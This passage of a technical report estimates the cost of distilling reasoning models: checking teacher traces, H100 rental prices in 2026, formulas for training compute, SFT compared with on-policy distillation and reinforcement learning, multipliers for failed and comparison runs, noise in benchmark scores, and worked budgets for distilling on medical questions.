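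Specialists need much less time if they check questions instead of traces. With 16 answers per question, 10,000 traces come from 625 questions. If a specialist can establish the right answer to each question in ten minutes, the work takes 104 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on every trace would take 1,670. A program can then check all the traces against those answers. This only works when the answer is short enough for a program to recognise, such as a number, a name or a category.

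For answers of that kind, a majority vote may replace the specialist. Guha and colleagues tested this by having R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each. A student trained on the traces that agreed with the majority scored 81.9%, and one trained on the traces that matched expert labels scored 82.8%, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of about 1,500 opinions. Both beat R1, which scored 73.9%. Voting doesn't filter out a mistake that the teacher makes every time, so it is a poor choice where the teacher is often wrong.

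If the answers are long and open-ended, a buyer can still have a specialist check a random sample to decide whether the whole dataset is good enough. Checking 200 traces takes about 33 hours and costs $3,300 at $100 an hour. If 20% of them are faulty, the rate in the full dataset is probably between about 14% and 26%, whether it contains 10,000 traces or a million.

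## What it costs to train the student

Once the traces exist, the cost of a training run depends on the size of the student, the number of tokens it trains on and the price of renting GPUs. An estimate based on these is good enough for a budget, though a real run can easily cost twice as much.

### From tokens to GPU-hours

Training compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When the student reads a token and predicts the next one, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it. This backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the parameters and on the inputs to each layer, and each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, so

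**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs**

The token count includes the questions because the student processes them, even though they are excluded from the loss. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

Dividing by the speed of the processor gives the time:

**GPU-hours = training FLOP / (useful FLOP per second × 3,600)**

Nvidia advertises about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H100 in the 16-bit format common in training. Real runs are slower because the GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40% utilisation, is reasonable for a well-organised run. Training a student with 32 billion parameters takes 1.92 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per million tokens, which is 480 seconds, or 0.133 GPU-hours, at that speed. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, one epoch costs about $0.33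 per million tokens.

### The price of a GPU-hour in late 2026

$2.50 is now a little low, because H100 rents rose during 2026 after falling for years. The research firm SemiAnalysis combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and contract surveys into an index. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $6.62 for the second half of 2023 and $2.80 for March 2026. The data company Silicon Data recorded a rise from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by early August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

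Two news reports on the same analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz give different figures for how much rents have risen since January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% for the H100, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%. One of them may have confused the actual rise with the gap between today's rent and what it would have been if the chips had lost value steadily. The difference hardly matters for a budget, since a rent of $2 in January would now be $3.08 or $2.70.

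Individual offers vary much more than that. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives on-demand prices of about $2 to $12 and cites an aggregator's median of $3.39. The article is on the website of Akash, which itself rents out H100s for $2.73. S&P Global Energy, which is launching daily GPU price assessments, notes that differences in contract terms, service type and provider make comparable capacity hard to price.

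Long contracts are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October quote of 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, for a five-year contract covering 128 servers. Neither contract suits someone who needs a few GPUs for an afternoon, so $3 per GPU-hour is a fair working price for a small project.

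The table applies the formula at three prices. The highest, $5.97, is what Amazon charges for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Student | GPU-hours per million tokens | At $2.50 | At $3 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.029 | $0.07 | $0.09 | $0.17 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.033 | $0.08 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
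| 32 billion parameters | 0.133 | $0.33 | $0.40 | $0.80 |

Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one epoch therefore costs about as much per token as buying the traces from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, at $0.41 per million tokens. Traces from GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million tokens, so the student could train on them for 35 epochs before training cost as much as the traces. A dataset of 10,000 traces with 4,000 tokens each contains 40 million tokens, so one epoch costs $16 for the 32-billion-parameter student and $4 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

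### Checking the formula against real runs

*Compress-Distill* is a good test of the formula because it reports both dataset size and training time. Its 283,335 raw Qwen traces averaged about 2,500 tokens each, or 708 million in total. For one epoch with a 9-billion-parameter student, the formula predicts 26.6 GPU-hours, and the actual run took 26.7. The method isn't precise enough to expect such a close match, since the average length is approximate and the calculation assumes that the team trained on H100s. But the result suggests that 40% utilisation is achievable.

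The s1 run was less efficient. Training the student on 4.7 million tokens for five epochs took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with the 3.1 predicted by the formula. Its GPUs did useful work at only about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $0.88 per million tokens per epoch instead of $0.40. For a student of this size, a range of $0.40 to $0.90 is therefore safer than a single figure. The corresponding range for a student with 8 billion parameters is $0.10 to $0.22.

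Training a small agent can be even less efficient. Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on tool-use traces in 1 hour and 23 minutes with four H200s, or 5.5 GPU-hours. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but computes at the same speed. If the SFT stage used the study's default of 24 updates with 256 traces each, the formula predicts at most 3.1 GPU-hours, assuming every trace reached the limit of 30,000 tokens. Most traces were probably much shorter, which would make the real gap larger.

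### What makes real runs more expensive

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more work per token as the trace gets longer. For a student with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide), it adds about 5% to the cost at 5,000 tokens and a third at 32,768. If the training program pads short traces to match the longest in the batch, mixing traces of very different lengths also wastes computation.

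Memory determines how many GPUs a team has to rent. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores the gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the model. A 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs about 512 GB before it processes any text. An H100 has 80 GB, so the minimum is seven GPUs, though a team would normally rent a full server of eight or more. An 8-billion-parameter student needs 128 GB, which fits on two. Using more GPUs increases the total GPU-hours because they lose time exchanging data. Training only LoRA's added parameters removes most of this memory requirement and up to a third of the computation, so the same student can fit on fewer or cheaper GPUs.

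GPUs cost the same whether they are working or not. If an engineer spends half an hour fixing a configuration file while 16 GPUs sit idle, the delay uses 8 GPU-hours, more than s1's final run. Downloading the model, preparing the data and compiling the software also add to the cost, and these fixed costs are a larger share of the total for small jobs.

Teams also save checkpoints, which are copies of the student at different points in training. A checkpoint that can be used to resume the run also contains the optimiser's data, and takes up roughly 400 GB for a 32-billion-parameter student. Storage is fairly cheap, but the GPUs may sit idle while the program writes the file, and someone has to test the checkpoints to find the best one. In one of the SFT runs described below, the best checkpoint came early, after 285 of 1,140 updates, when the team had used a quarter of the GPU-hours.

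A provider's minimum rental can be more than the job needs. The Amazon price above is for a server with eight H100s, which costs $47.76 an hour. Renting it for a day costs $1,146, even if the training takes less than an hour, whereas 7 GPU-hours at the same rate would cost about $42. Providers that rent by the minute or hour avoid this problem when they have capacity, but SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time sometimes costs less than $2 an hour, according to Narahari, but an interrupted run loses everything since its last checkpoint.

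### Paying by the token

Managed fine-tuning services run the GPUs and charge for each token the student trains on. In 2025, Together AI's service charged roughly $0.50 per million tokens for models with up to 16 billion parameters and $1.50 for those with up to 69 billion. Its prices may have risen since, along with GPU rents.

At those prices, the service costs about five times the formula's estimate for an 8-billion-parameter student and nearly four times for a 32-billion-parameter one. The gap is much smaller for real runs. Repeating s1's training would cost about $35 on a managed service, compared with $21 on rented GPUs at $3 an hour. The extra $14 is less than an engineer would charge to set up 16 GPUs, and far less than a day's minimum rental.

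The price difference starts to matter with large datasets. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens for three epochs would cost $4,500 through the service and between $1,200 and $2,700 on rented GPUs. A team that plans many runs at that scale has a good reason to learn to manage rented GPUs itself.

### On-policy distillation

SFT is the cheapest way to train on a teacher's output. The student generates no text during SFT, so the GPUs can process all the tokens of a trace in parallel. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempt at each task, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. The student learns what the teacher would have predicted at each point in that attempt, including after the student's own mistakes. But the student must keep generating new attempts throughout training, one token at a time.

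In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) measured how much more compute this takes. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one model as experts in different domains, then combined the experts' skills in one student. One setup mixed mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other used three agent tasks: household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and database queries. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter student, in GPU-hours on the B200, a newer chip than the H100.

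| | Mixed skills | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 383.3 | 415.8 |
| Ratio | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Generating the teachers' traces (not in the ratio) | 13.6 | 45.3 |

B200s rented for about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?*. At $5.65 an hour, the SFT runs cost about $146 and $102, and the on-policy runs about $2,170 and $2,350. Generating the student's outputs, including its interaction with the simulated tasks, took 86.5% and 92.5% of the on-policy training time. Teacher scoring took less than 3%.

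The ratios exclude the cost of generating the teachers' traces, validation, testing and the other runs in the search for good settings. Trace generation matters most for the comparison, because SFT needs the traces, while on-policy distillation needs only the tasks. If the cost of the traces were added to SFT alone, a single on-policy run would cost 9.7 times as much as a single SFT run in the first setup and 6.6 times as much in the second. The ratios rise again with more runs, because every SFT run can reuse the same traces. With five runs to test five learning rates, on-policy training would cost about 13 times as much as SFT in the first setup and 15 times as much in the second.

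The extra spending made almost no difference to the skills the students were learning. In the mixed setup, SFT gave the student 98.2% of the experts' improvement over the original model, and on-policy distillation gave it 97.9%. For the agent tasks, the figures were 99.0% and 99.3%. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

These experts started from the same model as the student and probably wrote in a style it could easily learn, so someone who buys traces from an unrelated teacher is in a different position. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy training had looked better than SFT, three of which involved a larger teacher and a smaller student. When they tuned SFT properly and trained only on successful traces, its disadvantage shrank in all four. It fell from 7.6 points to 0.1 in one comparison, but about 2.8 points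 remained in two others. For three of the comparisons, they chose the settings using the same tests on which they reported results, which could inflate the tuned versions' scores.

On-policy distillation does less damage to the student's abilities outside the target domain. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned the agent tasks from 8-billion-parameter experts, SFT closed 99.3% of the gap between the original student and the experts, while on-policy distillation closed 73.3%. However, the student trained with SFT lost an average of 14.8 points on other tests, compared with 3.3 for the one trained on-policy. An actor who wants only one capability could accept the larger loss, but someone building a general assistant probably couldn't.

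In practice, the method also requires an open-weight teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. Running the teacher adds little to the cost.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher during training, but the student has to attempt each task several times, and a program or another model has to grade every attempt. As in on-policy distillation, most of the cost usually comes from the amount of text the student generates.

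Du and colleagues measured 5.5 GPU-hours for SFT of their 4-billion-parameter tool-using model and about 47 for the reinforcement learning that followed, or 8.5 times as many. At the H100 price of $3 per GPU-hour, SFT would cost about $17 and reinforcement learning about $141, though H200s cost more to rent. Preparing the traces had cost about $100, so reinforcement learning was the most expensive part of the project.

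The gains in Du and colleagues' study came from reinforcement learning. The untrained student averaged 25.9 points over three tests of tool use. SFT alone lowered this to 22.7, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 32.6. A student trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 32.7, using 58 GPU-hours, so the SFT stage added nothing to the final score. Doubling the amount of SFT made a smaller student worse on all three tests. Yet Xie and colleagues got excellent results from SFT on agent tasks, using traces from expert models related to the student and a learning rate tuned for each student. Du and colleagues may have used a poor learning rate for SFT, or their student may have struggled to learn from a much larger, unrelated teacher.

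The gap between the stages can be far wider. In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long research reports. They first fine-tuned it on traces from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which taught it to plan, search, review its evidence and cite its sources in a fixed format. Using the teacher cost about $369 with a batch discount. They then reserved 10,368 H100-hours for the main reinforcement-learning run. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $31,100, or 84 times the cost of the teacher.

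The run had 1,400 steps, so each step took about 7.4 GPU-hours, slightly more than s1's entire final run. Each attempt was slow because the model had to run a series of searches and write a long report. The GPU-hours don't include the fees for those searches or for the second Gemini model that graded the attempts. Research reports have no answer key, so the grader had to write criteria for each question and then score every attempt at each stage of the work.

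The model averaged 55.5 on four tests of research reports, the highest score among the open models compared, some of which were larger. The team built much of its system on an earlier project, DR Tulu, so a team starting without it would probably need more than one training run of this size.

### When SFT is enough

SFT alone has worked well when the student already has most of the necessary knowledge and the task ends in a short answer. It did so for s1 and OpenThoughts3 in mathematics, for the medical questions in *Compress-Distill*, and for the classification of court opinions. For such tasks, one run costs between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars at most of the dataset sizes discussed so far, so SFT is worth trying first, even if it might not be enough.

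An actor has a stronger case for paying for a later stage in any of these situations:

- The student has to carry out long tasks with tools, and SFT has left it worse than before.
- No available teacher is good enough, so the student has to improve through its own attempts.
- The work is open-ended, and copying examples teaches the format without making the results good enough.
- The student has to keep its general abilities while it learns a specialised field.

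Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, tested the last situation in finance, medicine and law. They trained a copy of the student on the specialised data, keeping it close to the original, then used it as the teacher for on-policy distillation. The resulting students kept much of the improvement from ordinary SFT and scored 4.8 to 5.0 points higher on general tests. This avoids the cost of an external teacher but requires training two models instead of one.

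Reinforcement learning also multiplies the cost of grading where answer keys are missing, because the buyer has to pay to have each of the student's attempts graded. Reinforcement learning is therefore most expensive in some of the fields where SFT is most likely to fall short.

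## Failed runs, comparison experiments and evaluation

The training prices above are for a single run that works. Teams usually train several students before they get one worth keeping, and the run multiplier measures how much this adds:

**run multiplier = training compute of all runs / training compute of the released run**

A team whose first run succeeds has a multiplier of 1. A crash raises it, because a run that fails halfway without a usable checkpoint wastes half a run's GPU-hours. A bad learning rate or a dataset that doesn't help also raises it. The rest of the increase comes from ablations, which are comparison runs that change one choice to measure its effect.

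Many ablations only confirm that a choice doesn't matter. Hugging Face's researchers tested ideas for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, by training a model of about 1.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each time. Their report, *The Smol Training Playbook*, describes a comparison of six versions of the attention mechanism, four of which performed about equally well. By the formula for training compute, each run took about 230 GPU-hours, so all six would cost about $4,100 at $3 per GPU-hour.

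A small distillation project can reach a high multiplier without doing anything unusual. If a team tries four learning rates, loses another run halfway through, and then tests three other datasets of the same size, it pays for 7.5 runs to get one student model.

### Published multipliers

OpenThoughts3 gives the most direct estimate for distillation. Guha and colleagues ran a thousand or more experiments, which add up to about 31.6 million examples at the usual 31,600 each. That is 26 times the 1.2 million in the final dataset, or about 27 times with the final run included. The estimate assumes the same number of epochs throughout. It may also be a little high, because some runs used as few as 316 examples to show how scores change with dataset size.

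Training probably cost less than generating the teacher's answers in these experiments. At 4,000 tokens per example, training a 7-billion-parameter student for one epoch costs about $11, or $11,000 for a thousand runs. The teacher's answers cost about $300 per dataset, so a thousand entirely new datasets would have cost $300,000. The actual bill was lower because experiments on filtering could reuse the same answers, but multiplying the training cost by the number of runs would still leave out most of it.

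The multiplier also rises as the final run gets smaller. If Guha and colleagues had stopped at 31,600 examples, the same thousand experiments would have given a multiplier of about 1,000. The s1 project had a multiplier of about 61 with only four comparison runs because its final run was tiny.

The best records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind the Olmo models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million hours, for an overall multiplier of 5.6, but the figure differs greatly between stages:

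| Stage | GPU-hours, all runs | GPU-hours, final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training (more pretraining, on selected data) and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| SFT | 300,000 | 21,300 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |

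The SFT stage is the closest to distillation. At $3 per GPU-hour, its final runs would cost $64,000 and all its runs $899,000. The search over four learning rates described at the start accounts for little of the difference. Two of those runs count as final because the team merged their models, and the other two would make up only about 7% of the development hours. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high multipliers after pretraining to experiments with data, reward functions and training settings. Their count excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours used to generate synthetic data on a different type of chip.

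Pretraining has a low multiplier because the final run is so large compared with the experiments before it, so projects that are mostly pretraining have low multipliers overall. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) counts 813 development runs for Ai2's earlier models. These took 680,000 of 1.65 million GPU-hours, which gives a multiplier of 1.7, or 1.5 by energy use. SmolLM3 seems to be similar. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's playbook, reports that SmolLM3's ablations and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run took.

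The newer Ai2 paper says the earlier project spent about half of its compute on development. The earlier paper's figures put the share at 41% of GPU-hours and a third of the energy, so the increase to Olmo 3's 82% was larger than the newer paper suggests.

### Why frontier laboratories are a loose comparison

Denain and Wu estimated shares of research spending for three companies, which imply multipliers of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4 for MiniMax. OpenAI's multiplier is based on about $500 million spent on final runs in 2024, out of $5 billion for all research and development computing.

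Both of OpenAI's figures are uncertain. Epoch AI based the total on press reports about investor documents, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. MiniMax's estimate depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without their final runs, the share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, though this is an underestimate because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

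Even exact figures would be a poor guide to the cost of a distillation project, because these companies pursue many lines of research at once. A company at the frontier also has to test ideas at large scale that no one else has tried. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than computation. Research GPUs stand idle more often than those in a final run, while people wait for results or fix failed jobs, so spending ten times as much on research as on the final run buys less than ten times the computation.

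### What an imitator can skip

Someone who copies a published recipe, with the same data and student, can avoid most of these experiments.

Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports a more ambitious replication. One researcher with a single server followed an open recipe, based mainly on SmolLM3's, through mid-training, SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in "a matter of weeks". If the server had eight GPUs and ran continuously for four weeks, it used about 5,400 GPU-hours, which cost about $16,000. That is about a thirtieth of what Hugging Face spent on ablations and debugging. This supports the view that imitators can skip most of the development work, although the account is the company's own and completing the same stages doesn't guarantee equally good results.

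The savings shrink when the imitator changes part of the recipe. Anyone working in a new domain has to compare question sources and filters again, because the best choices differed between mathematics, code and science. Even the published recipe may not suit someone who wants a model for only one of these fields. At each stage, Guha and colleagues chose the option with the best average across all three, so their final recipe was not their best one for science.

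A new student needs its own learning rate, number of epochs and difficulty filtering, and the best training method can change too. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) compares several methods on three base models, all fine-tuned on s1's thousand examples. Which method scored highest on AIME24 depended on the base model. These were diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, so the result may not apply directly to ordinary students.

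A new teacher changes the length and format of the traces. The team has to check that the student can learn from them and that they fit within the training limit, which may take one or two trial runs.

A multiplier of 1 to 2 therefore seems reasonable for an exact repeat. For a new domain, 5 to 15 is plausible, with the upper end close to Olmo 3's SFT stage. These are rough judgements. For very small datasets, it makes more sense to budget by number of runs, because training on a thousand traces costs so little that a team could afford dozens.

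### How precise a test score is

A team can only choose between its students if the test is precise enough to tell them apart. If a student answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

A score of 50% on 30 questions, the length of an AIME test, has a standard error of 9.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 68%. Two student models tested on different sets of 30 questions would have to score about 25 points apart before the team could be confident that one was better.

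Some of this error comes from the choice of questions, since another 30 might have suited the student better or worse. The rest comes from the student, which picks each token partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Sampling several answers to each question reduces only the error from this randomness. With k answers per question,

**standard error = √((B + W / k) / n)**

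where B is the variance of the student's success rate from one question to another, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at the same question. For example, suppose a student solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. B is then 0.16 and W is 0.09, which gives these errors for a 30-question test:

| Answers per question | Error from the student's randomness | Total standard error |
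|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 7.3 points |

Sampling 64 answers per question instead of 10 barely changes the total error, because the remaining error comes from having so few questions and only a longer test can reduce it.

Repeated sampling is more useful for comparing students on the same test. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, most of the error from the choice of questions cancels out, but the error from randomness in their answers remains. This randomness also inflates the winner's score. If ten equally good students each took the test in this example once, the best score would on average be about 8 points above their true accuracy. With 64 answers per question, the excess would be about 1 point.

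### How much scores change in practice

A score from a single test run can be misleading. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports AIME24 scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 under 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. The scores ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%, so one seed could make the student look twice as good as another. The average was 28.4%, close to the 28.7% that Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found for the same model with ten seeds in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

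Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end looks too high for AIME24, because randomness on 30 independent questions should produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points. The higher figures may refer to the gap between the best and worst seeds. Their later results, averaged over ten seeds, have standard deviations of up to 8.9 points on AIME24.

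They then varied the test conditions:

- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by up to 15%.
- Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8%.
- Running the same model on five different computing clusters produced differences of up to 8% on AIME24.
- Switching between two evaluation programs changed the AIME24 score of a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 from 22.2% to 17.7%.

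The wording of the prompt and the limit on answer length also mattered. Lowering the limit saves money but cuts off answers that might have been correct. Even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the model tested in *DoubtLess* (2026) reached it in 13% of its attempts at AIME 2025.

Because of this noise, a team that trusts published scores might pay for an extra training stage without getting a better student. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested students that had gone through extra reinforcement learning, most of those based on the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain. The developers of one group of these students, Open-RS, had reported improvements of 10 to 15%.

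SFT on reasoning traces held up better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME24 before such training, 19.0% after training on the s1.1 data and 30.5% after training on the first OpenThoughts dataset. The student trained on the second OpenThoughts dataset reached 53.0%, but it scored 46.9% on OlympiadBench, a collection of harder competition problems, where its predecessor had scored 55.6%. Its developers had not reported results on OlympiadBench, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers chose their data to suit the tests they did report.

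Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Five may be too few, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs can give different results. Averaging scores over several tests also helps. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives three sets of results for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, each with eight answers per question. The model's score on one 30-question competition ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, while its average over four competitions stayed between 34.0% and 35.3%.

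### What evaluation costs

Testing a reasoning model costs more than one would expect from the number of questions, because its answers are long. Sampling 64 answers to each of 30 problems produces 1,920 answers. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 19.2 million tokens, about four times as many as in s1's training set.

Ten thousand tokens per answer may be too low. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged slightly more during reinforcement learning, and the two models tested in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* averaged between 17,000 and 21,500 on competition problems. The table therefore also includes answers of 20,000 tokens. Its last row uses the tests in *DoubtLess*, which have three answers to each of 528 problems from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

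The table's figures for a student on rented GPUs are based on a speed of 2.5 million tokens per GPU-hour, roughly the speed at which *Compress-Distill* ran its large teacher. This comes to $1.20 per million tokens. The other two columns show the cost of running the same test on a teacher through an API.

| Test | Output tokens | Student on rented GPUs | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
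| 30 problems, 10 answers each, 10,000 tokens | 3 million | $4 | $1 | $42 |
| 30 problems, 64 answers each, 10,000 tokens | 19.2 million | $23 | $8 | $269 |
| 30 problems, 64 answers each, 20,000 tokens | 38.4 million | $46 | $16 | $538 |
| Seven benchmarks, 3 answers each, 20,000 tokens | 31.7 million | $38 | $13 | $444 |

The student's costs could be several times higher on less efficient software. At the rate Guha and colleagues generated the OpenThoughts3 traces, a thorough test on 30 problems, with 1,920 answers in total, would take 35 GPU-hours and cost about $106, or about five times as much as s1's final training run.

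The seven-benchmark test is better value for most teams because it costs less than generating 64 long answers to each of 30 problems and covers almost 18 times as many questions. A team with 15 candidate students would pay about $570 to test them all this way, but could save most of that by rejecting obvious failures with a few dozen questions and testing only the best candidates in full. Testing every checkpoint of every run would multiply the cost again.

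### Fields without a public test

In a field without public tests, a team has to pay specialists to write them. The costs in the table are based on one hour of work per question at $100 an hour, as for the training questions discussed earlier. The table also gives the standard error of a 50% score when the model answers each question once.

| Questions in the test | Standard error | Cost of writing the test |
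|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | $3,000 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | $10,000 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | $20,000 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | $50,000 |

Halving the error requires four times as many questions and therefore costs four times as much. A second specialist should also check the questions, which would add to the cost.

Having the teacher model write the test would be far cheaper, but the result could be misleading. If the teacher gets an answer wrong, a student that repeats the error may be marked correct. Holding back some of the training questions for the test avoids part of this problem if specialists have confirmed the answers. But this test mainly measures how well the student handles questions like those it trained on, and the team may care about a different kind of task.

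If a test has open-ended answers, someone also has to grade every answer from every student. At the rates assumed earlier for checking traces, having a specialist grade one student on 200 questions costs $3,300. Grading 15 candidate students would cost $50,000, which is more than writing the questions, and grading ten answers per question would raise that to $500,000. Using a model as the grader would reduce this to a few hundred dollars at most, plus the cost of checking the grader.

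An actor who skips evaluation avoids these bills but doesn't find out whether the training worked. A falling training loss only shows that the student is predicting the teacher's text better, including its faults. If they picked Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the weakest teacher in Guha and colleagues' comparison, they might never learn that QwQ-32B would have produced a much better student. They also couldn't tell which checkpoint to keep, whether to pay for reinforcement learning, or whether SFT had made the student worse, as it did for Du and colleagues' tool-using model.

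Reading the student's answers helps only if the reader knows the field. A distilled student learns the style of a capable teacher, so its wrong answers can look as careful and complete as its correct ones.

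## The full budget at four dataset sizes

Medical licensing questions make a convenient test case for a full budget. Large public sets of them exist, they come with answer keys, and several groups have published what distillation achieved. The calculations below use four fixed assumptions:

- 8,000 output tokens per trace
- a yield of 0.8
- a student with 32 billion parameters
- three epochs of training

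A trace length of 8,000 tokens is generous for this field. In *Compress-Distill*, correct traces for MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, averaged 3,490 tokens from the Qwen teacher and 1,304 from gpt-oss-120B. The Qwen teacher's traces for graduate-level science were closer to 8,000 tokens, so that length suits someone whose target is a harder subject.

The yield looks about right. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) had two open-weight teachers answer 141,628 medical questions, one three times and the other twice. Removing wrong answers, empty explanations and unusually long responses left 549,162 English examples, or 78% of the total if every run covered every question. Three epochs also has a precedent. *OctoMed* (2025) trained a medical model for three, with up to 16 correct traces per MedQA question.

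### The traces and one training run

Keeping 1,000 traces takes 1,250 requests and 10 million output tokens, which cost $200 at $20 per million. The student then trains for three epochs on 8 million tokens. This takes 3.2 GPU-hours according to the formula for training compute, and costs $8 at $2.50 per GPU-hour or $9.60 at the working price of $3.

| Kept traces | Requests | Output tokens bought | Traces at $20 per million | One run at $2.50 | One run at $3 |
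|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 10 million | $200 | $8 | $9.60 |
| 10,000 | 12,500 | 100 million | $2,000 | $80 | $96 |
| 100,000 | 125,000 | 1 billion | $20,000 | $800 | $960 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 million | 10 billion | $200,000 | $8,000 | $9,600 |

The questions themselves would add less than 1% to the teacher's bill, so the table leaves them out.

The traces cost 25 times as much as one run at every size, or 21 times at the higher GPU price. Both costs rise in proportion to the number of traces and to their length, so these cancel:

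**traces / one run = (output price / yield) / (epochs × training cost per token)**

In prices per million tokens, this ratio is ($20 / 0.8) / (3 × $0.33), or about 25. With an open teacher at $0.41 per million tokens, the traces instead cost less than half as much as one run at $3 per GPU-hour.

The ratio of trace cost to training cost also falls when several runs share the same traces. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of distillation's energy use, treats the energy needed to generate the teacher's output as nearly fixed and finds that reuse matters most for small students. In dollars, a team that trains five students on one set of traces spends five times as much on the traces as on training, and a team that trains 25 spends equal amounts on traces and training.

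### Three cases

In the first case, someone repeats a public recipe with an open teacher. The second case uses the same recipe with a closed frontier model as the teacher. In the third, a team develops a new recipe in a field without answer keys, as if the medical questions asked for a written treatment plan instead of a multiple-choice letter. That team has to find its own questions, build its own test, pay specialists and train many student models.

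The low and high assumptions for each case come from the prices and factors worked out earlier, except for the engineering hours, which are guesses. Engineers and specialists both cost $100 an hour.

| Assumption | Public recipe, open teacher | Public recipe, closed teacher | New recipe, no answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $0.41 to $1.82 | $14 to $30 | $0.41 to $30 |
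| Factor for access losses | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Training cost per million tokens per epoch | $0.40 to $0.90 | $0.40 to $0.90 | $0.40 to $0.90 |
| Run multiplier | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 15 |
| Questions | Public | Public | Taken from textbooks by a model, or written by specialists in an hour each |
| Checking | Answer key | Answer key | Model grader and a sample of 200, or a specialist for every trace |
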